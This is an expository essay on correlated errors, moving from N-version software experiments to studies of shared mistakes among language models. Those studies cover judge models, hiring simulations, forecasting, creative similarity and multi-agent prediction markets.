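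Experts can also share errors because they reason alike. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), US households predicted the inflation surge of 2021–2022, while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. This shows that well-informed people can agree and all be wrong in the same direction, but one episode can't establish that households are better forecasters, since they may have been lucky.

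Correlated errors also weaken the case for very large panels. The psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick recommended in 2014 that people average only the judges with the best recent records, such as the top five. At an error correlation of 0.3, averaging five equally accurate judges gives most of the error reduction that a panel of any size could, so leaving out the weaker judges sacrifices little accuracy.

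### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write a program for the same task. The system runs all the programs and uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input is tiny.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students couldn't discuss the work with one another but could consult reference books.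 Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed. Since every input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

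Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some coincidences would happen even with independent failures. To calculate how many, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

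and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

Subtracting the chances of zero failures and exactly one failure from 1 gives the chance of two or more. With the measured failure rates, this predicts that two or more programs will fail on about 127 inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

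Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program, which failed on only 936 inputs in total, failed on all 323 of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers measured the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, that angle is 180 degrees when the chosen point is in the middle and zero otherwise, but these programmers allowed for only one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The specification was clear, so Knight and Leveson blamed a misunderstanding of geometry.

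The published counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, which gives a correlation ρ of only about 0.02. A correlation this small barely affects an average, but it greatly raises the chance of rare joint failures. Two judges who each err with probability p err together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p² is the probability if their errors are independent. The average failure rate here was 0.0007, and at that rate even a ρ of 0.02 makes the second term far larger than the first. A forecast of joint failures that assumes independence would therefore be far too low.

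Voting still helped. The programs each failed on an average of about 702 inputs in a million, while a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37. That is a nineteenfold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs written without any contact can fail together. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Programmers work independently, so two programs fail together on that input with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs,

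chance of a joint failure = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate. The result equals p², as independence requires, only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, knowing that one program failed suggests that the input was hard, and so raises the chance that another failed.

Suppose programs never fail on 99 per cent of inputs and fail 10 per cent of the time on the other 1 per cent. Each program's failure rate is 0.1 per cent. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority of three fails on 0.028 per cent of inputs, which is better than one program but much worse than the 0.0003 per cent that independent failures would give.

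Majority voting raises the failure rate if programs fail on hard inputs 60 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of inputs are hard and programs never fail on the rest, a single program fails on 0.6 per cent of all inputs and a majority of three fails on 0.65 per cent. Eckhardt and Lee give a condition for when several versions are better than one. With three versions, voting reduces the failure rate by the average of θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) over all inputs, where θ is the probability that a version fails on a given input, so voting helps when this average is positive. Inputs with θ below one half raise the average, and inputs with θ above one half lower it, except that inputs on which every version fails or none does contribute zero.

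Writing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent if everyone finds the same inputs hard. A later extension of the model, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considers programs developed by different methods. If θA and θB are the difficulties of an input under two methods, the chance that both programs fail is the product of their average failure rates, plus the covariance of θA and θB. If inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

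The cost of writing several programs used to limit N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions so cheap that people are experimenting with the technique again. In terms of the model, asking one language model for ten programs resembles asking ten programmers to use one method. The code is new each time, but the same inputs may still be hard for all ten programs to handle correctly.

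### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They thought properly disciplined development would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They also denied that a longer specification leads to more diverse programs. Their own specification described only what the program should do, while the 64-page specification in a newer UCLA study included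 detailed algorithms, which left programmers fewer choices.

The critics said that this newer study, of six programs in six languages, had contradicted the result. Of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested whether the programs failed independently, and that counting identical faults doesn't show whether they did. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined this in a closer study of the 27 programs.

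Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a better objection about what counts as failure. If two of three programs are wrong in different ways, no wrong answer gets a majority. Knight and Leveson answered that the system still fails to do its job. Which view is right depends on what happens when the programs disagree. In that case, a Swedish railway system turned its signals red, and the Airbus A310's flap control disconnected and left the crew with backup procedures. Disagreement is useful in such systems, but an aircraft that can't stay in the air without its computers needs a right answer.

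The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a separate NASA experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to their reply, the experiment tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently. Its development method was close to the one the critics favored, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

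Both experiments used small programs written for research, so they don't show how correlated failures are in large commercial systems. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. They objected to relying on an assumption of independence to certify a system that lives depend on. US aviation rules allowed critical systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours. If three programs each failed once in a thousand hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion hours, which would meet that standard. But if even one failure in a thousand is caused by something that defeats all three, they fail together about once in a million hours.

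## Measurements of shared errors across language models

Researchers can look for shared errors in language models the way Knight and Leveson looked for them in software, by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were random. It is harder to tell whether this is because the models resemble one another or because some questions mislead everyone.

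### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. The first has 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

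The leaderboard analysis used only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement on correct answers. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance agreement is much lower.

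| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance | Pairs above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 0.42 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Helm | 0.60 | 0.33 | 97.5% |

Résumés have no answer key, so Kim and colleagues measured the gap between each model's rating and the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these gaps correlated at about 0.65.

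On the Hugging Face data, agreement on joint mistakes was 0.066 higher for two models from the same company and 0.076 higher for two with the same architecture. The company effect was 0.022 on Helm and too small to distinguish from zero on the résumés. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was 0.135 higher on Helm and 0.05 higher on the Hugging Face data.

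Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, called CAPA, uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

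CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49 per cent of questions and both wrong on 9 per cent, and they would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 9 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 49 + 3 = 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly tied between the same two options but choose different ones don't count as disagreeing completely.

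Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. However, the data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence of the trend.

### When one model marks another's work

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because grading by hand is slow. Without an answer key, the grading model will accept mistakes it would have made itself.

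Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets only 60 right, all of them among those 80. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model can lose marks if it gets the judge's 80 right and 10 more, because the judge marks those 10 as wrong. If the two share 6 of the stronger model's 10 mistakes, it scores 86 instead of 90.

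When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, the judging models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Picking a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove this bias if the two models make the same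 mistakes.

Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and it rose more when the two models had made different mistakes before training. This relationship weakened but remained when Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

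### Twenty firms with twenty models

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Every firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20 per cent got none. Five or six firms choosing at random would leave about the same share without an interview.

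The comparison with random ranking may exaggerate the models' shared errors. Firms that judge candidates for the same job well should agree about who is unsuitable, and 20 perfect judges would all interview the same 25 per cent of candidates and reject the other 75 per cent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the résumés may have been poor fits. So the 20 per cent figure is evidence that different models made similar decisions, but it doesn't measure how many of the people rejected everywhere deserved an interview.

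In a second simulation, 30 firms with one job each competed for 60 applicants. The results mostly supported Peng and Garg's theory. When all the firms used one model, the best applicants were less likely to get a job, but those who were hired got firms they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked applicants at random.

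Firms hired the best people when they used recent models from five companies. These models were more alike than randomly selected models, but accurate enough to offset the disadvantage of their similarity.

### How much agreement difficulty explains

Random choice is also a doubtful baseline for the leaderboards, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 75 per cent of mistakes and the others attract 12.5 per cent each, two models that choose independently will give the same wrong answer, when both are wrong, with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59. That is almost exactly the agreement on Helm. Kim and colleagues mention this limitation.

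Jo, working with Manish Raghavan and with Nikhil Garg, who was also one of Kim's coauthors, reanalyzed data from both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each item i two numbers, dᵢ for how easy the item is and aᵢ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

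The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo chose the values that best fitted the results, subject to some constraints. Jo then subtracted the predicted probability from each result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model with a predicted probability of 0.7 has a remainder of +0.3 if it is right and −0.7 if it is wrong. If two models' remainders tend to rise and fall together, the models agree more than expected from their abilities and the items' difficulty.

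When the analysis treated every item as equally difficult, the models appeared strongly correlated. When it let difficulty vary, the correlations on HELM shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. The correlations on the Hugging Face data also shrank but did not disappear.

Jo treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as one that is hard to reject. This is reasonable if the option would tempt anyone. But if every model learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the option will look equally tempting, and the method will count a flaw in the models as difficulty in the question.

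Jo's first theorem shows that no amount of data on right and wrong answers can by itself determine whether models err independently. Any pattern of results could have come from models that are independent once the type of question is fixed.

How strongly agreement between two models suggests copying depends on how difficulty varies across the questions. Suppose two models answer the same half of the questions correctly. If every question is equally hard, independent models would agree half the time, so agreement on every question would strongly suggest copying. But if half the questions are so easy that no model misses them and the rest are impossible, two unrelated models would produce the same results.

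The proof extends this idea to any number of models. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on a question. The proof defines one type of question for each pattern, as common as that pattern is in the data. On the type for "right, wrong, right", the first and third models always succeed and the second always fails. Each model's result is fixed within a type, so one model's result gives no further information about another's. In general, m models need at most 2ᵐ types.

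A question's difficulty can depend on the model, because two models may always answer it correctly while a third never does. An analyst therefore has to decide which differences between questions to treat as innocent explanations for shared errors. Jo advises basing this choice on theory and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

### How a uniform population hides its own similarity

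The choice of models also affects the result, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo analyzed only OpenAI's models from Helm, their errors appeared uncorrelated, although the models probably share much of their design and training. The method had counted the questions that most of them missed as hard. When Jo added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the estimated difficulty fell and the OpenAI models' shared mistakes became visible.

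Jo saw the same effect with 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction program, that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. They looked independent until the analysis included other types of program. So a low correlation after adjusting for difficulty could mean that the models are independent, or that all the models in the analysis are too alike for the method to detect what they share. Jo couldn't determine which was true of Helm.

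The result was clearer in the Hugging Face data. In a version of the analysis with two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters that seemed to match their developers rather than the subjects they were good at. Jo concluded that some monoculture remains in this data.

Jo's result depends on each question having its own difficulty. It does not require models to be more similar on hard questions as a group, so it is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Goel and colleagues had argued from that finding that difficulty was not a significant confounder.

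Some pairs of models agree more than others, and these differences are better evidence that the models share something. A question's difficulty is the same for every pair, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why models from one company agree more than equally accurate models from different companies, or why Google's and Writer's models matched almost perfectly. Difficulty could explain why more accurate models agree more, since they get the easy questions right and miss the ones with subtle traps.

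### Which correlation to use

The raw correlation, whatever its cause, is the right measure for judging how reliable a panel's vote is. Suppose models are right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 50 per cent of the time on the other half, and are otherwise independent. Their overall accuracy is 70 per cent. The variance of their accuracy across questions is 0.04 and the variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the raw correlation is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, even though the correlation after adjusting for difficulty is zero.

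The majority of a large panel would be right nearly always on the easier half and half the time on the rest, or 75 per cent overall. A buyer who saw only the zero would expect the panel to be right almost every time.

The adjusted correlation matters when the buyer decides how to improve the panel. If a question is too hard for any judge, adding a model from another company won't help, but better evidence might. If the models share a false belief, a judge with a different background could correct it. One way to tell these cases apart is to give people the same questions and see which ones they find hard. As Jo notes, this requires choosing which people to compare the models with, and people share blind spots too.

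### Forecasts that share an outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Because some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation was then 0.78.

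At this correlation, the formula gives an effective number of forecasters of 1.2 for three models. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the upper limit, for an unlimited number of models.

Part of the correlation is mechanical, because both errors contain the same outcome, as the economists' errors about inflation did. Suppose two forecasters who know nothing each toss a coin to choose between 40 and 60 per cent, and half the events happen. Each forecast has a variance of 0.01, and the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96, even though the forecasts are unrelated.

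Spiro's published figures for the models' accuracy, bias and correlations imply that two models' forecasts for the same question typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points. The gap can be estimated from the models' errors because the outcome cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. Averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a mean squared error of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three, and 0.175 for a typical model. The Metaculus crowd's error was much lower, at 0.084.

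The crowd's accuracy also allows a rough estimate of how much correlation comes from the models themselves. If nobody could have forecast better than the crowd, its squared error of 0.084 would come entirely from unforeseeable events. Subtracting this from both the variances and the covariances of the models' errors leaves an average correlation of about 0.5. The crowd's forecasts weren't perfect, and the models may have seen some outcomes in training, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the estimate suggests that unforeseeable events don't fully explain the correlation and that the models share substantial faults. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that the correlation doesn't measure.

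Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human judges. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions, because their errors would be measured against the same outcomes as the models' errors. Kim and colleagues' résumé correlation has a similar weakness, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating.

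### Whether people absorbed the models' errors

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts tended to move toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when people learn more.

After Spiro controlled for that, each 10-point gap between the crowd's earlier forecast and the models' was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points toward the models. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points toward them, so the data are compatible with no influence. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that people were unaffected. Metaculus forecasters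 are also unusually skilled and may rely on chatbots less than most people.

Another test compared errors by subject, such as technology or health. Across five subjects, the correlation between the crowd's biases and the models' biases was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterward. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. But with only five subjects, the change could easily be chance, and a statistical test found no significant difference.

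### Similar answers when none is wrong

People also ask language models for slogans, stories and ideas, and these requests have no wrong answers. Similar answers are still a problem, because someone who asks five models for ideas hopes to get different ones.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between pairs of responses on a scale where 1 means identical. Responses from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same motto word for word.

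Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are a poor baseline, because answers to unrelated requests don't share a topic. Using responses from 43 of the models in Jiang's study, they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72.

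Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When asked for a metaphor about time, Jiang's models used a river in 90 per cent of their responses.

That could reflect narrowness in the models or the popularity of the metaphor among people. Neither study includes a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human responses but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of it.

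They also showed that better prompts can increase variety. They collected new responses from 15 more recent models, using prompts that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the responses they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

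### Models from 2026

Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Spiro mostly tested models released in 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Mixed, easier questions | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error correlation | 0.46 | 0.38 |
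| Within a family | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Between families | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Effective number of judges, out of 15 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The last row applies the formula for averages to Chen's average correlations, so it is only a rough guide to the value of a vote. Chen measured raw correlations in whether models answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues measured agreement on wrong answers, so comparing the two studies can't show whether models have become more alike. But Chen's results show that errors were still strongly correlated in 2026 and that choosing models from different families reduced the correlation only slightly.

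Other studies have had different results on how much model families matter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Even if every pair had the lower correlation, the 17 models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make Fermi estimates (rough guesses at a quantity) and found no clear difference between families.

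In that experiment, one model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around that model's average. Averaging them therefore removed the random variation, as the theory of repeated runs predicts. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.64 and 0.67 when extreme quantities were given less weight. Averaging across the 15 models didn't reduce the error on each question, though it would have reduced it almost fourfold if the models' errors had been unrelated.

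A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The shared mistakes probably explain much of the shortfall, but weaker models outvoting stronger ones may explain some of it.

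When every model is wrong, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can succeed. Chen proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often this happens. Suppose three models each miss half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they all fail on one question in eight. But they could instead all fail on a quarter of the questions, twice as many, if each model also failed alone on a different quarter. Each model would still miss half the questions, and the errors of every pair would still be uncorrelated.

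Chen found such an excess in a larger test of 67 models, including GPT-5.5. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while statistical models based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2 to 3 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A few mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading would also inflate the rate by making every model appear to fail the same problem.

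Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent of them.

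## Experiments with agents that pool their answers

One early experiment suggested that language models could form a useful crowd despite their shared errors. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) pooled twelve models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, only a large difference would have been significant. On Spiro's 568 questions, the average of three newer models' forecasts had about 1.8 times the squared error of the human crowd. The two studies used different models, questions and crowds, so neither refutes the other. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

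Later experiments have looked at how much a group of agents gains from its size, from discussion and from mixing models.

### A market of identical traders

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a particular answer turns out to be right, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70 per cent chance that it is. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built such a market for AI agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*.

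Traders in this market buy from a program that sets prices by the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If traders hold q₁ shares of one answer and q₂ of the other, the rule defines

C = b × ln[exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b)]

price of the first answer = exp(q₁/b)/[exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b)]

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The constant b, here 100, determines how much money it takes to move the price. Traders who want the highest expected profit should buy until the price equals their own probability estimate, so their trades reveal what they believe.

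Begin and colleagues gave their agents a simpler rule. Each agent names an answer and states its confidence. If the confidence is higher than the price, the agent spends a fraction of its money equal to the difference between the two, up to 95 per cent. For example, if the price is 50 cents, an agent with $100 that is 95 per cent confident spends $45, which raises the price to 68 cents. A second agent with the same confidence and budget then spends $27 and raises it to 76 cents.

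The agents traded one after another for three rounds on each question and kept their winnings for later questions, so accurate agents gained influence. They all ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with 8 billion weights. Each trial had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, and each question offered one right and one wrong answer.

| Agents in the market | Accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
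| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | – | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.67 | 1.5 |

There was no measurable benefit from using a market of forty agents instead of a single agent. The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, so the experiment doesn't show that the market made the agents worse either. On most questions, nearly all the agents were right or nearly all were wrong.

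The main correlation Begin and colleagues report is slightly higher, at 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. They measured it among honest agents in markets that also contained agents instructed to bet against the truth. When copies of the same model answered separately, without a market, the correlation was 0.59, which makes ten agents worth about 1.6 independent ones. Most of the correlation therefore doesn't depend on the agents seeing the same prices.

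### What preference optimization changes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate examples of good answers. They then often use preference optimization, which moves the model toward answers that people prefer, or that a model of their choices predicts they would prefer. Begin and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, a common method that uses pairs of answers to the same request. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

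They compared saved versions of the same model from before and after this step to isolate its effect. Two of the pairs belong to Tulu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and one comes from researchers at Princeton.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
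| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before preference optimization, so random errors may explain some of its low starting correlation. The Tulu pairs are better evidence, and all three pairs together are good evidence that preference optimization raises the correlation between copies of one model.

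Training can make the errors of a model's copies more correlated without making a crowd of those copies less accurate. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on 70 per cent of two-choice questions, and the model gives that answer 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent, and the error correlation between its copies is 0.32. If training makes the model give the same most frequent answers 95 per cent of the time, its accuracy rises to 68 per cent and the correlation to 0.78. In both cases, the majority of a large crowd of copies would be right on 70 per cent of questions. After training, there is less random error for a vote to remove, so one copy does almost as well as the crowd.

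When Begin and colleagues lowered Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation also rose, from 0.54 to 0.85, while accuracy hardly changed. They consider temperature a lesser cause than preference optimization, but both may raise the correlation by making a model give the same answer more often.

Begin and colleagues conclude that markets of language models become more monocultural as the models become more aligned. Their data support this for copies of one model. Showing that preference optimization also makes different companies' models make similar errors would require comparing pairs of those models before and after preference optimization.

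The experiment has other limits. All the models except the larger Tulu model had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Testing common misconceptions makes shared errors more likely, because similar training texts probably contain the same false claims. With only two options, all wrong agents give the same answer, whereas on an open question their wrong answers could differ and be outvoted by the correct one.

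### Temperature, roles and a second family

Begin and colleagues tried to make the agents' errors less alike, but a lower correlation does not help if it comes from adding random mistakes. Running each agent at a different temperature, from 0.2 to 1.8, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, but accuracy fell from 70.4 to 66.0 per cent. When all the agents ran at a temperature of 1.5, the correlation was only 0.21, which would make ten agents worth 3.4 independent ones, but one agent's accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent.

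Prompts that assigned the agents roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked better. The correlation fell to 0.44 and the market was right 73.2 per cent of the time. The increase in accuracy is within the margin of error, but roles take almost no effort to try.

Using different base models produced the lowest correlation. Across four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), the average error correlation was 0.68 for two agents on the same model and 0.40 for two on different models. Begin and colleagues put the effective number for ten agents at about 2.2, but this applies only if all ten run on different models. If five run on one model and five on another, 20 of the 45 pairs still share a model, and the same formula gives about 1.75. The published results don't give an accuracy figure for a mixed market.

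The same formula gives the limit for a very large population divided equally among the four families:

1/(0.68/4 + 0.75 × 0.40) = 1/0.47 ≈ 2.1

So thousands of agents on these four models would be equivalent to about two independent judges. This estimate is calculated from the measured correlations, and nobody has tested such a population. Adding more families with the same correlations could not raise the number above 2.5.

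### Voting over repeated answers

Agents that share a model can still gain from a vote if their mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gave five copies of a small Qwen model the same questions and compared a majority vote on their first answers with a vote after the last round of debate. In each round, every agent reads all the answers and then answers again.

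| Test | One agent | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 81% | 99% | 76% | 67% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| Medicine | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Formal logic | 49% | 54% | 56% | 48% |
| Average of seven tests | 72% | 77% | 74% | 71% |

Voting almost eliminated the arithmetic errors, which suggests that most were slips the model didn't usually repeat. It gained less than one point on the medical questions, as one would expect if the model kept making the same mistakes. Voting also raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on school mathematics from 76 to 94 per cent, and debate gave the same result.

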